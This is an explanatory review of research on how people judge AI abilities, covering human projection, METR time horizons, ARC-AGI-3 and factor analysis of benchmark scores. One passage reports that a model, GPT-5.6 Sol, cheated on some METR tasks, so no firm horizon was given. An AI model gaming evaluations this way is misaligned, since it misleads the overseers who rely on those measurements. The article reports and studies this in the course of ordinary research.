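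Their arithmetic and calculus example is more realistic. Suppose a user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The user gives the weaker model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all 100 correctly. The user gives the stronger model all 300, and it fails the 100 on single-variable calculus. Its accuracy is only 67%, but it gives twice as many right answers. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful, since 200 − 100 = 100. The stronger model is worse only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

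Vafa and colleagues express the harm from errors as a deployment threshold, the confidence someone needs before using a model for a question. If one wrong answer cancels out the benefit of α right answers, the threshold is α/(1 + α). An error therefore cancels out one right answer at a threshold of 50%, 9 at 90%, 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%.

They then scored how well people's beliefs matched the actual results of eight models. If someone's confidence in an answer is b, the score gives credit of b when the answer is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. Dividing the total by the most credit possible gives a number between 0 and 1. Four of the eight models show the pattern:

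| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranks first of the eight models at a threshold of 50% and last at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, and that smaller ones do better when mistakes are serious.

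The evidence for a reversal is weak. GPT-4 still ranks first at the 90% threshold, and the scores at 99% span only 0.013, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were in wrong answers. The figures imply that this confidence averaged about 61% for Alpaca and 63% for GPT-4. Someone who needed 99% confidence would rarely use either model.

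These confidence levels are also BERT's estimates. Vafa and colleagues did not ask anyone about GPT-4 or Alpaca by name, and for a given pair of questions, the estimate depends only on whether the model answered the first one correctly. A model that is right more often therefore gets higher estimated confidence on the second question, including when it gets that question wrong. This could also happen with real users, but here it follows from how the researchers built the estimate.

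The score also doesn't account for how many mistakes a model makes. Because it divides by the most credit possible, a model with ten wrong answers can rank below one with a hundred if people were slightly more confident in the ten. So GPT-4's last place doesn't mean it would cause the most harm in use. All eight models are from 2024 or earlier, and the comparison would have to be repeated on current models, which make fewer errors on questions like these.

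The individual failures are more convincing than the ranking. Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about the marginal propensity to consume, which made people more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, but failed a question about which of two scenarios contained something clearly immoral, when one was a stabbing and the other was a parent taking away a child's games. A person who could answer the first question in each pair could nearly always answer the second.

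In a small additional study, Vafa and colleagues compared how well people predict the answers of AI systems and of other people. They used only high-school chemistry and logic puzzles, and told respondents that the answers came from AI systems or humans without saying which. When respondents were confident that the next answer would be right, or expected it to be wrong, they were correct more often if a human had given it. This fits the idea that people judge AI systems by rules that work better for people, but the human answers came from only 15 people.

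### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) call one such rule human projection, the assumption that whatever predicts human performance also predicts AI performance. They studied it mainly through difficulty. In their model, people assume that anyone answering questions has one level of ability, each question has one level of difficulty, and success depends on both. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised tests, makes similar assumptions.

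A teacher learns the most about a pupil's ability from right answers to hard problems and wrong answers to easy ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong pupil solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 80% and 20%. If the teacher starts out thinking a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak, a right answer raises the chance that the pupil is strong from 50% to 54% on an easy problem and to 75% on a hard one. A wrong answer lowers it to 33% on a hard problem and to 20% on an easy one.

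This reasoning works for an AI only if the same problems are hard for it. Dreyfuss and Raux represent the difficulty that a person expects an AI to have as

λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At λ = 1 the person assumes that the AI has trouble with exactly what people have trouble with.

To test this, they used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. They defined a problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults in their online samples who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, and human difficulty barely predicted which ones.

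They then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. For each percentage point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, participants' expectations fell by about two-thirds of a point for the person and a third of a point for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of answering the easiest problems correctly and about a 65% chance on the hardest. They overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

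The shallower slope for ChatGPT could mean that people projected only partially, making some allowance for the difference between an AI and a human, or that they simply thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux found that for the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, their expectations of others fell with difficulty almost exactly as the remaining participants' expectations of ChatGPT did (0.35 against 0.32 points). So the slope alone is no evidence that people thought different problems were hard for ChatGPT.

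In the next part of the experiment, participants estimated ChatGPT's chances of solving a hard problem, learned whether it had solved a different one, and estimated again. As predicted, a success raised expectations more when the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more when the problem was easy for people. The estimated effects imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. For failures, the difference was about 5 points.

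Similarity may explain part of this. Participants always had to predict performance on a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem was both more impressive and more relevant to the prediction. A failure on an easy problem suggests low ability, but the easy problem is less like the hard one, and these opposing effects would explain why difficulty mattered less after failures. Dreyfuss and Raux mention this possibility. An experiment that also asked participants to predict performance on easy problems could separate the two explanations.

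They don't call human projection a mistake in general. Someone who knows little about an AI needs a starting point, and human performance is a familiar one. How well it works depends on whether the same problems are hard for people and for the AI. If a model solved every school problem, for example, people would expect too little of it on the hard ones, but they wouldn't be misled by failures on easy problems.

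People also seem to project their own preferences onto AI. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) compared how people predicted the choices of a generative AI and of other people. Their own choices influenced their predictions of the AI almost as strongly as their predictions of people, but their predictions of people were considerably more accurate. The study concerns what an AI would choose rather than what it can do, but the small study by Vafa and colleagues also found that people judged AI and humans in much the same way and were more accurate about humans.

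### A human name and a strange mistake

Dreyfuss and Raux next tested whether human projection leads people to use AI for the wrong tasks. They sorted the mathematics problems into an easy set, which people got right 78% of the time, and a hard set, which people got right 23% of the time. The AI's success rate was 66% on both, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

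Participants first made 60 practice decisions, each time giving a problem to a person or to the AI and then seeing whether their choice had solved it. Then they decided who would do ten more problems of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a humanlike logo and appeared to type its answers. For another 58, it was a "black box" with no human features.

In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. A smaller share chose the best policy with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%). Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to the humanlike presentation, which they say encourages people to assume that an AI that beats humans at hard problems must also beat them at easy ones.

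In their theory, someone who projects completely never settles on using AI for only one kind of problem, because they conclude that it is either better than people at everything or worse at everything. Yet most of the Morgan group used it for only the hard problems. Either they didn't project completely, or 60 rounds of practice taught many of them that the AI's strengths were different from people's.

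The effect on the best choice is also less certain than the effect on overuse. An earlier sample of 309 people showed less overuse with the black box, but no increase in the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants hadn't realised how much the two sets differed in difficulty, so they told the second sample that one set was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level. The black box also lowered expectations of the AI from the start. Overuse remained lower when they controlled for this, but with fewer than 60 people in each group, the size of the difference is quite uncertain.

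Overusing the AI did not do much harm here. Over the final 20 problems, the best policy would produce 14.4 right answers on average, giving everything to the AI would produce 13.2, and never using it would produce only 10.1. The harm could be completely different with other success rates, or in a job where easy mistakes are dangerous.

Their last experiment was about textual similarity rather than difficulty. It used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website that matches each question to a stock of answers checked by humans. Dewey's answers are nearly always sound, but some answer the wrong question. When a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat and advice on brands of baby food are equally useless. But a person who misunderstood the question might conceivably give the first answer, and would be much less likely to give the second.

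Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers from a chatbot called Dewey, followed by two useless ones. Half saw useless answers that other parents had rated as reasonable misunderstandings, and half saw unreasonable ones. The unreasonable answers reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a list of articles. Dewey was chosen by 39% of those who had seen unreasonable errors and 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15 people) used it.

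Dewey's strange errors came from its method of matching texts, and most of its answers were useful. The parents who lost trust were judging it as they would judge a human adviser, for whom a baffling reply is a bad sign. But the experiment tested only Dewey, so it can't show whether chatbots that make strange mistakes also tend to make more mistakes. If they do, distrusting them would be sensible.

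### One general ability or several?

Someone who thinks an AI has one general level of ability will generalize from its performance on any task to any other, however different the tasks. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, tested whether people think this way. In January 2023, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores.

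Without feedback, people expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Their estimates for another person fell when they thought they had done badly themselves, but their estimates for the AI depended much less on their own score. This may still be consistent with human projection, because Dreyfuss and Raux also found that human difficulty was less strongly linked to expectations for the AI than to expectations for people. They attributed at least part of that difference to people expecting more from AI overall.

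Kelly and colleagues used item response theory to infer what abilities people believed the AI or the other person had. A version with a separate ability for each topic predicted people's estimates better than one with a single overall ability. So people recognised that an AI could be better at some topics than others. But they expected its abilities to be much more closely correlated across topics than another person's, even after seeing its scores.

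This was clearest with the less accurate AI. People's initial estimates were too high overall, but too low for mathematics and video games. After the first round of feedback, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by a similar amount, including the two they had already underestimated. They seem to have lowered their estimate for mathematics because the AI did worse than they expected in art history.

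Kelly and colleagues chose language models separately for each topic so that the AI's scores would match those of the human participants. "The AI" in this study could therefore be a different model in art history than in mathematics. The study shows that people were slow to notice a pattern of strengths they had been shown, but it can't show that they were wrong to expect a real model's abilities to be correlated across topics.

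*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how people's opinions of an AI carry over between tasks that have little in common. Its 240 participants used one simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, in varying order. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task and saw the correct answer every time.

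If someone's estimate of the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher. This is probably partly because some people are optimistic about everything, although the analysis tried to allow for such differences. The assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate, but not once the analysis included what participants had come to believe.

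If models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, accuracy on grammar is some evidence about trip planning, and a sensible user should carry over part of what they have learned. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict when they treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. Whether 3 points in 10 is too much or too little depends on how strongly abilities correlate across real models, which a study with a scripted assistant can't measure.

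These participants saw ten answers in a row, while respondents in the survey by Vafa and colleagues saw only one. That may explain why beliefs carried over here, when most random pairs of questions in the survey changed no beliefs. One answer about a sitcom may be too little to shift an opinion of an AI's arithmetic, even if many good answers would. The business owner whose chatbot has summarised meetings well for a month is closer to the participants who saw ten answers.

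### Does experience help?

People learn from feedback, but slowly and incompletely. In the trivia study, Kelly and colleagues found that estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets of questions and then much more slowly. After all 16 sets, people still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 questions above an equally accurate person. They had also learned its average score better than its scores on individual topics, which they still estimated as too similar.

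Biswas and colleagues compared how quickly participants learned about the assistant with how quickly their own expectations implied they should. Before each task, participants said what they would think of the assistant if its next answer were right and if it were wrong. These replies show how firmly someone holds an opinion, and so how far a consistent person should move after each new answer. Participants moved in the right direction but typically only about half as far, changing their estimate by about 5 points when the calculation called for 10.

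Slow learning matters in practice because participants were more likely to leave a question to the assistant when they thought it was accurate. They were less likely to do so when they were confident in themselves. Those who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire began with slightly higher expectations of the assistant. Because the accuracy levels were scripted, this doesn't show that these participants' expectations would be wrong for a real system.

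All these experiments gave people quick and unambiguous feedback, which everyday users often lack. A business owner may never find out that a client took offence at an email. People can misjudge even the time AI saves them, which is easy to measure. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) compared the time people expected tasks to take with AI to the time they actually took. People overestimated the time saved on both easy and difficult tasks. AI saved an average of about 26 seconds on the difficult tasks and no time on the easy ones.

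## Are tasks that are easy for people also easy for models?

In their belief experiments, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people's opinion of an AI rises most when it solves a problem that is hard for people and falls most when it fails an easy one. Both reactions make sense only if roughly the same tasks are hard for models and for people. If difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for models, a success is still evidence that a model is good overall, but success on a problem that people find hard is no stronger evidence than success on one they find easy.

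Researchers measure human difficulty by the share of people who fail a task, by the time skilled people need for it, or by an expert's label. These measures can rank tasks differently. Translating a long contract takes days, but few professional translators fail at it. With an anagram, many people either find the answer within a minute or never find it. Some of the apparent conflict in the evidence arises because studies use different measures.

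### Evidence against a shared ordering

ChatGPT 3.5 solved more of the school mathematics problems in Dreyfuss and Raux's study than the average person, who solved 67%, but it did worse than people on the problems that people find easy. For each extra percentage point of people who got a problem wrong, ChatGPT's chance of solving it fell by about 0.1 percentage points. The standard error was about as large, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.1. The data therefore rule out a close match between how hard problems are for people and for ChatGPT, but they are consistent with a weak one.

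In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did find that models do worse on questions that people find harder. They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. But the larger and more heavily trained models still made errors on easy questions, and even at the lowest difficulty, users couldn't count on getting either a right answer or a mistake they would notice. Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while the newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer. So even when models do better on easy questions on average, success on a hard question doesn't guarantee success on an easy one.

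The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), which describes a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some consultants did 18 tasks involved in inventing and marketing a new shoe. Those who had GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. Other consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on its brands. Using the spreadsheet alone led to the wrong answer, but the notes contained the information needed to correct it. About 84% of consultants without AI got the answer right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4.

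Both tasks were ordinary consulting work, and their difficulty for consultants would not have predicted which one GPT-4 would do badly. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the brand problem because they expected GPT-4 to get it wrong. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 can fail at an ordinary consulting task and that professionals can miss the failure, but not how common such failures are. It also measured consultants working with GPT-4 rather than GPT-4 alone.

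Benchmarks from the same year show a larger reversal. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the best model of late 2023 scored 39% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts scored 65%. On GAIA, a set of questions that people find conceptually simple, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The GPQA score overstates the model's ability in science, because each question has four options and guessing alone would score 25%. GAIA questions often require several steps of looking things up, which 2023 models did poorly.

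### Do people and models miss the same questions?

Average scores can hide whether people and models fail on the same questions. One measure of this is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a model each get 80% of questions right, their results would match on 68% of them by chance, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. Matching on 72% would give a kappa of about 0.13, and matching on 84% would give 0.5.

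*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) used kappa to measure agreement between AI agents and a human baseline on 500 questions about collections of documents. Each agent's kappa with the human baseline was only 0.06 to 0.24, even though their overall accuracy was similar. Models of similar ability had a kappa of about 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. People and models also made different kinds of mistakes. In one comparison, 64% of the failures unique to people were comprehension errors, while the failures unique to the model included equal shares of failures to find the right passage and failures to understand it (43% each).

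*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on letter puzzles and found that each model's results had a rank correlation of 0.28 to 0.42 with human difficulty. The models' average correlation with each other was higher, at 0.457, but it was calculated across whole puzzles, while the correlations with human difficulty were calculated across single words. Averaging over a puzzle removes noise, which can raise the correlation, so the gap may not show that models are more similar to each other than to people.

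Stronger models can also solve problems that people get wrong. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles with three correct judgements and 17.8% of those with none, so human difficulty was a useful guide to its performance. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles with no correct judgements, so human failure is weak evidence that a model this strong will fail.

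Expert labels of difficulty don't do much better. On the Arabic questions in *AraLingBench* (2025), models had a median accuracy of 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), average accuracy on French trivia fell steadily, from 60% on beginner questions to 52% on the middle level and 48% on expert ones. But on the topics that models knew least about, they stayed close to chance at every level, while five French speakers still did gradually worse as the questions got harder. Even a beginner's question about a television programme is hard for someone who has never come across the programme.

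Most of these studies had very few human participants, and noise in the human scores lowers any measured agreement. Agreement is also hard to measure when the questions are much too hard or too easy for a model. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested people and models on seven kinds of confusing sentence. People did worse on these than on simpler versions, but only models of intermediate ability showed the same difference, because weak models did badly on both versions and strong models did well on both. Qwen-32B-thinking came closest to the human ranking of the seven kinds by difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.857, but this is the best result among several open models and is based on only seven kinds of sentence.

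Even how much people disagree about an answer may be a poor guide to how well a model will handle it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined results on automatically grading short answers and found that questions on which human graders disagreed were not reliably harder for models to grade. Graders may disagree because a marking scheme is vague, while models have trouble with things like children's spelling.

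### Time horizons

The best evidence that tasks rank similarly in difficulty for people and models comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. METR had to use an expert's estimate instead of measured times for 29% of the 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

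A model then attempts each task about six times. If p is its chance of success and t is the time that a person needs, METR fits a curve of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It falls by β whenever the human time t doubles, and α sets the model's overall level. The 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β), the value of t at which the curve gives a success rate of one half.

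Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. A half-hour task is two doublings shorter, so the log-odds of success are 1.2 and the chance of success is 77%. For an eight-hour task, the chance is 23%. The 80% horizon, where the model succeeds four times in five, is only about 24 minutes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can be trusted with two-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

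Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task directly from the results of 26 AI systems and found that, across the whole set of tasks, the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI well. But two tasks of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the task length at which it was expected to succeed half the time. METR found that, on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length decides most of those cases.

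The relationship between how long a task takes people and how often AI succeeds at it also varies between kinds of work. METR found that time horizons grew exponentially at similar rates in other domains but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. On video understanding, human time and AI success were only weakly correlated. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), experienced workers judged AI answers to thousands of workplace tasks, and the share that needed no human intervention fell only slightly as tasks got longer. METR's tasks are self-contained programs or experiments with automatic scoring, where every extra step is another chance to break something, whereas a longer workplace document may just contain more of the same kind of content.

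### How long are the horizons now?

Horizons have grown so quickly that METR now has few tasks long enough to measure them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*), so a few results can change the estimate a lot.

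In June 2026, METR declined to give a firm time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the figure would have been 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can manage is doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Models did less well on tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America,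 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can finish a week of programming may therefore still do badly on a shorter task that depends on judgement.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. METR (2026) found that using other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR's human times also leave out failed attempts, so a task that most experts fail but a few finish quickly counts as short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

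### A trend that vanishes at close range

METR's results and the school mathematics results can both be right, because a strong relationship over a wide range can be almost invisible over a narrow one. Suppose a task's difficulty for a model has two independent parts, one that depends on human time and one that doesn't. If s is the standard deviation (the typical spread) of the first part and n that of the second, the correlation between human time and model difficulty is

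r = s / √(s² + n²)

When both spreads are 3, the correlation is 0.71. If a researcher selects tasks of similar length, so that s falls to 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.16, even though the model and the individual tasks are unchanged.

METR's tasks take people from one second to more than 20 hours, a range of about 16 doublings. School mathematics problems that take between half a minute and five minutes would cover just over three doublings. The 414 problems that Dreyfuss and Raux used varied widely in how many people failed them, but all of them would be near the easy end of a scale that also included day-long software projects, which most of the study's participants couldn't have attempted.

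Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that, in METR's data, difficulty for AI hardly changes as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line did.

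For software, then, success on a five-hour task is good evidence that a model can do most one-minute tasks. Success on a 20-minute task is much weaker evidence that it can do a particular 5-minute one, and most everyday comparisons are between tasks at least this close in length. A client email and a meeting summary might each take a business owner ten minutes, so knowing how hard they are for the owner hardly helps predict which one a chatbot will get wrong. But a narrow range of lengths isn't the only reason length can be a poor predictor. The workplace tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* varied widely in length, and success still depended little on it.

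### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation builds puzzles that people can solve and AI systems can't, in effect looking for cases where difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for AI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two to ten untrained people tried each task in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, and at least two of them solved it. But Margondai and colleagues report that only 62% of 13,405 recorded attempts succeeded, so an average person would not get a perfect score.

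The third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), came out in March and consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People could solve all of them. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the best AI system at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The same model could do about half of METR's 12-hour software tasks, so its score on the games was a very poor guide to its programming ability.

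The gap between people and models on ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in May. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

Those last two scores come from an adapted test setup, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. In the standard setup, the model has to decide which notes to carry forward as it plays. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard score also varied widely with the reasoning setting, which controls how much the model reasons before acting, and was only 17.5% on the low setting.

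The 99.9% score is not directly comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, because the older model was tested on the standard setup. With both models on that setup, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. How a model keeps track of its own reasoning also matters. With its reasoning setting turned off, GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapted setup.

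Which setup is fairer depends on the comparison. The standard setup treats all models alike, but the adapted one is probably closer to the conditions under which people played, because people remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer but rejects tools built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

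Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games. It had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions the median successful player needed on each level. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Many other models still do very poorly on ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize, in October and November 2026 Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. Both models are within about 35 points of GPT-6.2 on ARC-AGI-2 but almost 100 points behind it on ARC-AGI-3.

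## Do models that do well on one task do well on similar ones?

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others, whether or not the benchmarks look alike, so similarity can explain less of the pattern in their scores. Researchers estimate how much less using factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for human test scores. It separates variation in scores that is common to all the benchmarks from variation that only some of them share.

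### How factor analysis works

The researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, rescales every column to the same average and spread, and computes the correlation between each pair of columns. Factor analysis then looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce those correlations. With a single factor, a model's score on a benchmark is

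score = λg + e

Here g is the model's level on the factor, λ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly its scores depend on the factor), and e is the part of the score specific to that benchmark, including luck. If these specific parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. A benchmark's squared loading is the share of its variation that the factor accounts for.

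Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores on science and programming tests correlate at 0.72, science and summarising at 0.63, and programming and summarising at 0.56. A single factor with loadings of 0.9 for science, 0.8 for programming and 0.7 for summarising reproduces all three correlations exactly. The researcher then adds a test of email writing, which correlates at 0.54 with science and 0.48 with programming. Both figures imply a loading of 0.6 for email writing, so the factor predicts a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 between email writing and summarising. If the real correlation is 0.70, the factor leaves 0.28 unexplained, and the researcher can add a second factor that only those two tasks share. People who think the two tasks are alike would be right about that leftover part.

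In practice, software fits all the loadings at once, and it can always find another small factor in noisy data. To decide how many factors to include, researchers often use parallel analysis. They run the same calculation on tables of random numbers and keep only the factors that account for more variation than the corresponding factors from the random tables.

If every benchmark has a loading of 0.87 on one factor, that factor accounts for 76% of each benchmark's variation, and any two benchmarks have a correlation of about 0.76, however different they look. If two similar benchmarks also share half of the remaining 24%, their correlation is 0.88. The typical error in predicting one score from the other is then about 48% of the scores' standard deviation, compared with 65% for a dissimilar pair. So similarity can still improve predictions even when one factor dominates.

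### One large factor

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes two early studies of this kind. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models and found three correlated factors. The largest accounted for 33% of the variation that the tests shared. *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

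More recent studies also find a dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and parallel analysis supported no others. The loadings ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, and they don't follow subject matter closely. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a loading of 0.94. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, has 0.93, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam collection, has 0.83. These loadings imply that GPQA has a correlation of 0.87 with LiveCodeBench but only 0.78 with MMLU-Pro, even though most people would probably say GPQA is more like MMLU-Pro, another multiple-choice exam, than like programming.

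*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) introduces WILD, a much broader dataset in which 65 models answered the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. One factor accounted for almost 70% of the variation, and up to three factors passed parallel analysis.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first factor accounts for even more of the variance, 90%, across 19 models and five benchmarks. In tests of people, it typically accounts for 40% to 60%. But Krakauer's models came out over several years, and the later ones were better at everything than the early ones. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the figure fell to 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still had a positive correlation.

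Krakauer also found a correlation of just 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, a programming test, and suggests that programming and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. This figure comes from a separate comparison, not the one with 19 models, and required a minimum of only five models with scores on both tests. If there were only five, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.87 to 0.89. MMLU-Pro is also the newer test, so the models with both scores are probably recent ones that all do well on HumanEval, which would leave little variation to correlate. In Haznitrama and colleagues' much larger sample, the loadings imply a correlation of 0.76 between MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench.

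So people are broadly right to expect an AI's abilities to be strongly correlated across subjects, as participants did in the trivia study by Kelly and colleagues.

### Is the general factor just model size?

Larger models do better at almost everything, so the general factor might be little more than a measure of size. Kearns tested this with 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of weights, and then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but among models of the same size, those that are good at one task still tend to be good at others. This is to be expected, because models of the same size can differ in the amount and quality of their training text.

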